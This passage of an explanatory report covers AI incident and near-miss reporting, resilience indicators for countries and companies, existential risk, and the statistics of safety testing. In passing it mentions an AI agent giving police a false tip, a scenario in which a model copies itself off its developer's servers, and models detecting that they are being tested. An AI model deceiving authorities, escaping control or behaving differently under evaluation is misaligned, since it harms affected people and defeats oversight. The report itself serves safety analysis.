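Only 3.5% of the reports concern a real danger. If each report takes two days to examine, the regulator needs about five full-time staff, which is cheap if they prevent even one disaster. If the trigger instead picks up half of the harmless events, the regulator receives about 5,000 reports and needs about 45 people. Only one report in 280 then concerns a real danger, and a tired reader is more likely to miss it.

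International health rules combine a short list of diseases with a quick test for other outbreaks. Countries must always notify the World Health Organization of smallpox, SARS, wild-type polio and new subtypes of human influenza. For other outbreaks, officials ask whether the event is serious, is unusual, could spread internationally, or could lead to restrictions on travel or trade. If the answer to at least two of these questions is yes, the country must report the outbreak within 24 hours, even if nobody has confirmed the cause. The three immediate triggers that Gomez and colleagues propose are similar to the short list. But health officials had decades of experience with the listed diseases, and nobody knows how many false alarms a trigger for "loss of control" would produce.

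### Near-miss reporting and the example of aviation

Regulators can also learn from events that caused no harm. In autumn 1974, a United Airlines crew approaching Dulles airport near Washington misunderstood a clearance, descended too early and narrowly missed a mountain. United warned its own pilots but had no system for warning other airlines. Six weeks later, on 1 December, a TWA crew made the same mistake and hit the same mountain, killing all 92 people on board.

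The United States set up a confidential aviation reporting system in 1976. NASA runs it instead of the regulator, removes names from the reports and publishes the lessons. Pilots who promptly report an unintentional violation can usually avoid a penalty. International rules also state that the only purpose of accident investigation is prevention, not blame. Gomez and colleagues consider this essential, because people who expect punishment have a strong reason to keep quiet.

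The Dulles crash is good evidence that a near miss can reveal a specific danger before it causes an accident. It is much harder to show how much reporting has made flying safer overall, because aircraft, radar and training improved over the same decades.

Near misses also provide data when accidents are rare. If a system has no accidents in a year, its true average could still be as high as three a year, at the usual 95% confidence level. But if near misses fell from 60 to 30, chance alone would be unlikely to explain the drop. The count also depends on how willing people are to report. If near misses fall from 1,000 one year to 700 the next, but the share that staff report rises from 10% to 20%, the regulator will see reports rise from 100 to 140 and may conclude that safety has got worse.

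Neither the AI Act nor SB 53 requires developers to report near misses as such, though SB 53's rule on deceptive models comes close. The EU's voluntary code for general-purpose models calls for some information about near misses, but mostly in reports on serious incidents, and possibly not until 60 days after the incident is resolved. A danger that never became a serious incident might not be reported this way.

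Under the eighth criterion in the stress test, a near miss leads to an alert only if it could have caused harm at level 4 or 5 and could affect other developers or countries. The Medicare breach might qualify, because patients' records could have been taken and other companies run similar agents. Claude's false tip to the Philadelphia police probably would not, because misleading one investigation is unlikely to reach level 4. This threshold is reasonable for alerting officials in several countries, but too strict for a database meant for learning. Another company whose agent fills in forms on unfamiliar websites would want to know about the false tip and need only a short, anonymous description of what went wrong.

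## Measuring a society's capacity to cope, and catastrophes without recovery

Regulators learn from incident and near-miss reports what has gone wrong or nearly gone wrong. A government also needs to know how its country would fare in a shock it has never experienced, such as a biological attack planned with an AI model's help. Researchers can't plot a resilience curve for a shock that hasn't happened, so they measure conditions they expect to matter, such as hospital beds and stocks of medicine. The worst catastrophes, which allow no recovery, need a different kind of measure.

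### Indicators for a country

*Societal Capacity Assessment Framework* (Gandhi, Cihon and colleagues, 2025) proposes assessing a country's vulnerability, coping capacity and adaptive capacity. Vulnerability covers background conditions that make people more likely to suffer harm, such as poverty or heavy reliance on online services. Coping capacity covers the resources and systems for absorbing a shock and recovering soon after. Adaptive capacity covers policies that reduce the danger over years, such as training more security specialists.

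Nobody can observe these capacities directly, so an assessor has to choose measurable stand-ins. The prototype covers cyberattacks and chemical or biological attacks, two dangers that AI developers already test their models for.

| | Cyberattacks | Chemical and biological attacks |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Vulnerability | Share of people online, share of businesses with a recent cyber incident | Hospital beds per person, infant mortality, crowding, active extremist groups |
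| Coping capacity | Number of security professionals, how widely organisations install security updates | Stocks of medicine, disease surveillance, training for first responders |
| Adaptive capacity | Security standards for critical infrastructure, public knowledge of online safety | Screening of orders for synthetic DNA, long-term emergency planning |

Some proxies are much closer than others to the quantity they replace. For example, the number of security professionals is hard to find, so Gandhi and colleagues used the number of developers on GitHub, most of whom presumably don't work in security.

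The categories also overlap. The prototype counts hospital beds towards vulnerability, though they could also count as coping capacity because people need them after an attack. Gandhi and colleagues considered defining vulnerability as the harm that would follow if society did nothing in response. That would have cleanly separated vulnerability from coping capacity, but they decided it would be too hard to apply. An assessor would have had to estimate what would happen without hospitals or emergency services, which is harder than estimating how many people would have died in Puerto Rico without a hurricane.

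### The Australian trial

Gandhi and colleagues tried out the prototype on Australia using public data. The country had 2.5 hospital beds per 1,000 people, compared with an average of 4.6 in the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries. Its infant mortality was lower than the OECD average, at 3.2 deaths per 1,000 births compared with 4.0. About 30% of businesses with ten or more employees had experienced a cyber incident, compared with an OECD average of just under 20%.

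Some indicators seemed to contradict each other. A United Nations agency's cybersecurity index placed Australia in its top tier, yet only 15% of Australian government bodies met the required security practices in 2024. Both could be accurate if Australia has good laws and plans that its agencies don't follow. One entry for chemical and biological defence is a grade of B− against a NATO standard. The table lists "CLAUDE", presumably Anthropic's model, as the source of that grade.

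The main problem was the lack of a baseline. Much of the biological data came from the Global Health Security Index, which scores and ranks countries on their preparedness for outbreaks. On its measure of safeguards for research that could be misused, Australia scored only 50% but ranked second in the world, even though it didn't require companies to screen orders for synthetic DNA. Neither the score nor the rank shows whether the safeguards are good enough. Rankings only compare countries with each other, so if every country threw away half its antibiotics, the rankings for medical stockpiles would stay the same.

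Gandhi and colleagues did not define an adequate level of resilience or collect comparable data on other countries, so they gave Australia no overall score. They concluded only that the country may have room to improve in medical stockpiles, DNA screening, training for chemical and biological emergencies, and cybersecurity, especially in government.

One way to get a baseline is to specify the shock. A country of 27 million people with 2.5 hospital beds per 1,000 has 67,500 beds. If 90% are occupied on an ordinary day, 6,750 are free. The country could then handle an attack that put 5,000 people in hospital at once, but not one that put 10,000 there, at least until hospitals sent other patients home. The real limit would be lower if the victims were all in one city or needed intensive care. But unlike a ranking, a figure like this can be compared with a tolerance.

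### A version for companies

In *Assessing Company Contributions to Societal Resilience*, Simons, Saeri and colleagues (2026) adapted the framework to measure how a company's decisions about AI agents affect the resilience of the society that uses them. Their version has 16 indicators, most of which they based on an expert list of priorities for managing the risks of agents.

| Part | Indicators |
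| --- | --- |
| Vulnerability | How widely the company deploys agents, how much agents may do without approval, whether the company presents them as colleagues, what uses it rules out |
| Coping capacity | Stopping an agent quickly, recording what it does, sending risky decisions to a person, repairing the harm it causes |
| Adaptive capacity | Giving each agent a traceable identity, disclosing incidents, paying outsiders to find faults, setting risk thresholds, testing capabilities, outside testing by attackers, supplying defensive AI tools, giving customers controls |

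Simons and colleagues tested these indicators on 21 public documents from Microsoft. They searched for 306 keywords, read the matching passages and kept 142. The documents best covered measures that also fit Microsoft's product strategy, such as agent identities, testing and security tools. Coverage was weaker where a firm promise could cost the company money or expose it to blame. The researchers found no commitment to emergency shutdowns and little on disclosing incidents. A model that reached Microsoft's "critical" level of risk would face further review and safeguards, but the company did not rule out releasing it.

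The word "remediation" appeared often, but it generally meant fixing computer systems, not compensating people an agent had harmed. Microsoft's researchers had written seriously about whether agents' actions can be reversed, but Simons and colleagues found no binding commitment on the subject.

The exercise measures only what Microsoft has published, so it counts confidential safeguards as missing and includes safeguards that exist only on paper. A company could therefore improve its profile by publishing more. Simons and colleagues acknowledge this, and chose Microsoft partly because it publishes so much that any gaps would be informative. They have not yet checked whether different readers would classify the same passages the same way.

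No one has tested whether companies that cover more indicators have fewer or milder incidents. Simons and colleagues suggest using incident databases to find out. That comparison would need care, because a company that discloses its incidents would score better on one indicator and also have more incidents on record.

### Whether such indicators predict outcomes

Disaster researchers have had more chances to check their indicators against real events. In *Validating Resilience and Vulnerability Indices in the Context of Natural Disasters* (2017), Bakkensen, Fox-Lent and colleagues compared five American indices with the outcomes of disasters in the southeastern United States. Four of the five explained property damage in the direction theory predicted, but only three did so for deaths, and three for official disaster declarations.

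*How Valid Are Social Vulnerability Models?* (Rufat, Tate and colleagues, 2019) reports a similar test using Hurricane Sandy, which hit New York and New Jersey in 2012. The models were best at explaining how many households applied for housing assistance and poor at explaining how much property was lost. An index that helps in planning one kind of aid can therefore be nearly useless for another.

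The COVID-19 pandemic tested the Global Health Security Index, on which the Australian trial relied. In 2019 the index had ranked the United States first and the United Kingdom second, and both then had high death tolls. Abbey, Khalifa and colleagues (2020) concluded that the index did not predict how well OECD countries responded. But Ledesma and colleagues, several of whom had worked on the index, reached a more favourable result in *Evaluation of the Global Health Security Index as a predictor of COVID-19 excess mortality* (2023). They used excess deaths instead of reported deaths, adjusted for age, and found that better-prepared countries tended to have lower mortality. The unadjusted figures had made well-prepared countries look worse because these countries often record deaths more completely and have older populations.

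Small samples add to the difficulty. Across the 38 OECD countries, a correlation between score and outcome must exceed about 0.32 to be distinguishable from chance at the usual 95% level, and a real but modest benefit could easily produce a weaker correlation.

The evidence from disasters seems good enough to justify using indicators to find specific gaps, such as a lack of DNA screening, but it gives much less support to combining them into a single score. None of this evidence concerns AI. Bengio and colleagues report that research on disasters, health and climate suggests resilience measures can reduce vulnerability and speed recovery, but they found little concrete evidence that most such measures work for AI. Some measures, such as plans for responding to cyberattacks, are fairly mature, while others, such as software that detects AI-generated content, are at an early stage.

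### The case for resilience

People who favour investing in resilience mostly accept that the evidence is limited, but they expect prevention to become less effective. In *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (2024), on which Gandhi and colleagues build, Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues argue that controlling what AI models can do will work less well over time because the cost of training a given capability falls. More people can then build a model that has it, and some of them will leave out the safeguards. Society then has to avoid harmful uses, defend against them or remedy their effects. For instance, if criminals can use AI to find flaws in a bank's software, the bank can use AI to find and repair them first.

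Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor reach a similar conclusion in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They argue that limiting powerful AI to a few trusted organisations would be hard to enforce and would make everyone depend on those few, whereas resilience is useful whichever forecast about AI proves right. Part of their case is that AI will transform the economy over decades, as electricity did, which would leave time to adapt. If the change happens much faster, hospitals and utilities will have less time to prepare, and the case for holding back some capabilities becomes stronger. Bengio and colleagues report that people have taken up AI faster than the personal computer, though individual use can grow quickly while organisations change slowly.

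The newest version of the argument is economic. Jackson (2026), in *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance*, a paper for the research organisation RAND, expects "normal AI accidents" to become permanent. The phrase comes from the sociologist Charles Perrow, who argued that accidents are inevitable in systems that have complex interactions and leave little time to correct errors. AI agents are fast, unpredictable and often connected to such systems.

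Jackson's conclusion is that countries should compete on AI's net benefit, after subtracting the cost of accidents and misuse. A country that adopts advanced AI later could then overtake the leader by handling accidents better. Suppose AI brings the leader benefits worth 100 a year and costs of 90, so the leader gains 10. A second country starts five years later and keeps its costs 5% lower, at 85.5, so it gains 14.5 a year. It catches up after t years, where

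10t = 14.5 × (t − 5)

which gives t ≈ 16 years. The result depends heavily on how large the costs are. If they are 10 instead of 90, the leader gains 90 a year and the follower 90.5, and catching up takes 905 years. Jackson's argument therefore works best in a world where AI does nearly as much damage as good. It also works when the damage exceeds the good, since the more resilient country may still come out ahead while the other loses a little every year.

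### Who pays for resilience

Simons and colleagues object to the whole approach because talk of resilience can make a technology seem inevitable and shift responsibility to the people exposed to it, who are then expected to adjust. Companies have used the word this way in promotional material and in arguments against regulation.

This criticism applies to some of Jackson's advice to individuals, which is to double-check what AI tells them, limit their agents' access to bank accounts and keep some money where no agent can reach it. The advice is sensible, but the total effort of following it can be large and hard to see. If a million people each spend ten minutes a month checking a chatbot's answers, they spend two million hours a year. Twenty engineers working for a year, or about 40,000 hours, might remove the fault that makes the checking necessary. The chatbot's developer has little reason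 to pay for that work if its customers do the checking for free.

Jackson also assigns tasks to others. Companies can limit how many orders an agent may place in an hour, and utilities can keep a way to operate without AI. Whether resilience shifts the burden unfairly depends on how these tasks are divided and who pays. For example, a tax or insurance premium on AI developers could fund public preparations.

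Funding for AI resilience has been modest so far, with one large exception. Bengio and colleagues mention a $2 million fund set up by Microsoft and OpenAI and up to £4 million in British government grants. The exception is the OpenAI Foundation's pledge of $25 billion, which is for several causes including AI resilience. By comparison, pledges to a single data centre project, Stargate, total $500 billion over four years. Bengio and colleagues attribute the shortage partly to the benefits being spread widely. For example, a hospital that pays for a better way to detect outbreaks makes the whole region safer but bears the full cost itself.

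Money spent on AI that finds software flaws can also help attackers, unless defenders install repairs before attackers exploit the flaws. Where a country's organisations take months to install security updates, speeding up those updates may be a better investment than finding more flaws.

### When the first failure is final

In *Existential Risks* (2002), the philosopher Nick Bostrom defined an existential risk as one that could wipe out intelligent life originating on Earth or permanently and drastically limit its potential. He argued that humanity can't deal with such risks by trial and error, because it would have no chance to recover and learn from the error. People would have to foresee the danger and pay to prevent it.

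Most safety rules have developed through learning from accidents. The 1974 crash near Dulles killed 92 people, but airlines and regulators were still there to learn from it. Resilience also requires survivors who can repair, compensate or improve. Jackson's four scenarios range from a large net benefit to a large net harm, but none involves human extinction. Jackson and Bostrom are therefore mostly describing different dangers, and a country could reasonably accept both arguments.

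Mengesha accepts in *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies* that prevention still dominates the expected-value calculations for existential risk. In a world of eight billion people, lowering the probability of extinction by a hundredth of a percentage point saves 800,000 lives on average, not counting future generations, and no emergency plan could save those lives after an extinction.

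But Mengesha also thinks that further preparation may now add a lot, because AI companies' safety policies concentrate on prevention and leave the response largely to improvisation. Even a prevention system that worked 99% of the time would let some failures through. People working in nuclear safety and public health developed their emergency arrangements through decades of experience, but Mengesha considers this kind of learning "undesirable or infeasible" when failures become more severe and leave less time to react.

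Mengesha proposes a registry of plans instead. A public authority would write scenarios, such as a model that copies itself off its developer's servers but then fails to improve itself. AI developers, cloud companies, infrastructure operators and government agencies would each state in advance what would make them act, what they would do and what resources they had set aside. If a developer planned to ask a cloud company to cut off the copied model, the registry might show that the cloud company had no procedure for this. Mengesha acknowledges that organisations could file plans they have no ability or intention to carry out. Regular drills would expose some of these.

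The remaining disagreement is about how catastrophes happen. If a dangerous AI system or pathogen would pass through several stages where people could stop it, a good response at any stage can prevent catastrophe. If the first failure leads directly to catastrophe, only prevention helps. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (Gruetzemacher, 2026) similarly distinguishes cases where regaining control of an AI system would be extremely costly from cases where it would be impossible. The costly cases need a plan for containment and recovery. No such plan can exist for the impossible cases, so the only useful work is to prevent them or to change conditions beforehand so that control could be regained.

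### What can replace recovery time

After an unrecoverable event, performance never returns to any acceptable level, so the recovery time does not exist. An analyst could treat it as infinite, but then the expected recovery time is

p × ∞ = ∞

for any probability p above zero. A danger with a one-in-a-million chance would get the same score as one with an even chance. The other option is to average only the incidents that have ended, as GitLab does for its outages, and then the catastrophe drops out of the figures altogether.

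The natural replacement is the probability of crossing the point of no return within a stated period. Nobody can measure this directly for an event that has never happened, but analysts can break it down into barriers that stand before the threshold:

expected catastrophes per year = attempts per year × chance that barrier 1 fails × chance that barrier 2 fails once barrier 1 has failed × …

Suppose ten groups a year seriously try to make a dangerous pathogen with the help of an AI model. The model's safeguards fail in 10% of cases. A DNA supplier's screening fails in 10% of those, and health authorities fail to contain 10% of the outbreaks that follow. The expected number of uncontained outbreaks is

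10 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01 per year

or one a century. If no supplier screened its orders, the figure would be ten times higher.

Halving the failure rate of any one barrier halves the total risk, whether the barrier comes early or late in the sequence. Part of a society's coping capacity therefore counts as prevention. Hospitals and disease surveillance can stop a recoverable outbreak from becoming unrecoverable, even though they can't reverse deaths. In such cases the two camps disagree partly about labels, and the practical question is which barrier is cheapest to strengthen.

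The calculation is only as good as its conditional probabilities. A group skilled enough to get past the model's safeguards is probably also better at deceiving a supplier, and may choose a pathogen that is hard to detect. If the second and third barriers each fail half the time against such groups, the expected number becomes

10 × 0.1 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25 per year

or one every four years. That is 25 times as many, even though each barrier, tested separately against all ten groups, could still fail only 10% of the time. Testers who want a realistic figure have to let the same skilled team try every barrier in turn. Near misses help here too, since an attempt that got past two barriers is evidence about both.

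### A small yearly risk over a century

Probabilities for a single year can look reassuring even when the risk over a lifetime is considerable. If the chance of an unrecoverable catastrophe is 0.1% every year, the chance of at least one in a century is

1 − (1 − 0.001)¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.095

or about 9.5%. A tenfold cut in the yearly risk, to 0.01%, reduces this to about 1%. So does keeping the risk at 0.1% but ending it entirely after ten years. Someone who expects a short dangerous period, perhaps until researchers know how to control advanced AI reliably, will therefore be less alarmed by a given yearly figure than someone who expects the danger to last.

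A century without catastrophe is weak evidence about the yearly risk. Such a century has a probability of about 90% if the yearly risk is 0.1% and about 99% if it is 0.01%, so observing one barely favours the lower figure. The record is even less informative about extinction, because anyone able to consult it will find that humanity has survived so far.

### A thousand trials without a failure

Developers can run many more tests of a barrier than there are years in a century. Suppose a model refuses to help with a dangerous request in 1,000 independent trials out of 1,000. The highest failure rate p that is still compatible with this result at 95% confidence satisfies

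(1 − p)¹⁰⁰⁰ = 0.05

so p is about 0.003, or 0.3%. At any higher rate, a perfect score would occur less than 5% of the time. A barrier that failed 0.3% of the time would let through 3,000 of every million dangerous requests. To show with the same confidence that the rate is below one in a million, the developer would need about three million trials without a failure.

Even the 0.3% assumes that the trials are independent and that they resemble real use. Often they are neither. Testers tend to write a few scenarios and vary the wording, and a model that handles one version safely will probably handle the others. If the 1,000 trials consist of 20 scenarios with 50 variations each, and results within a scenario have a correlation of 0.5, they are worth roughly

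1,000 ÷ (1 + 49 × 0.5) ≈ 39

independent trials. The upper limit on the failure rate then rises from 0.3% to about 7%.

Real use also differs from a random sample of requests. An attacker keeps trying until something works and can then share the method, so the failure rate may jump from nearly zero to nearly 100% for anyone who uses it. Test results may not carry over to a model's next version, or to real use if the model can detect that it is being tested.

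Failures in deployment can also occur together. In July 2024 a faulty update from CrowdStrike, an American cybersecurity company, disrupted Australian banks, airlines, police and telecommunications at the same time. Gandhi and colleagues cite losses of more than A$1 billion. Thousands of organisations that depend on one AI model could fail together in the same way, although the CrowdStrike update did not involve AI.

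Suppose 1,000 hospitals each have a 0.3% chance of losing their AI system on any given day. If the failures are independent, about three hospitals lose their system on an average day, and hardly ever more than ten. If all the hospitals use the same model and it fails for all of them at once, the average is still three a day, but almost every day has no failures, and about once a year all 1,000 hospitals lose their system on the same day.

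When three hospitals are in trouble, neighbouring hospitals can take their patients, but they couldn't if a thousand were in trouble at once. Measuring a country's capacity to cope with trouble on that scale therefore requires knowing how many of its essential services rely on the same model. The prototype that Gandhi and colleagues tried on Australia has no indicator for this. The measure of deployment reach that Simons and colleagues use for companies comes closest, and a regulator could improve on it by asking hospitals, banks and utilities which models they depend on and how long they could manage without them.
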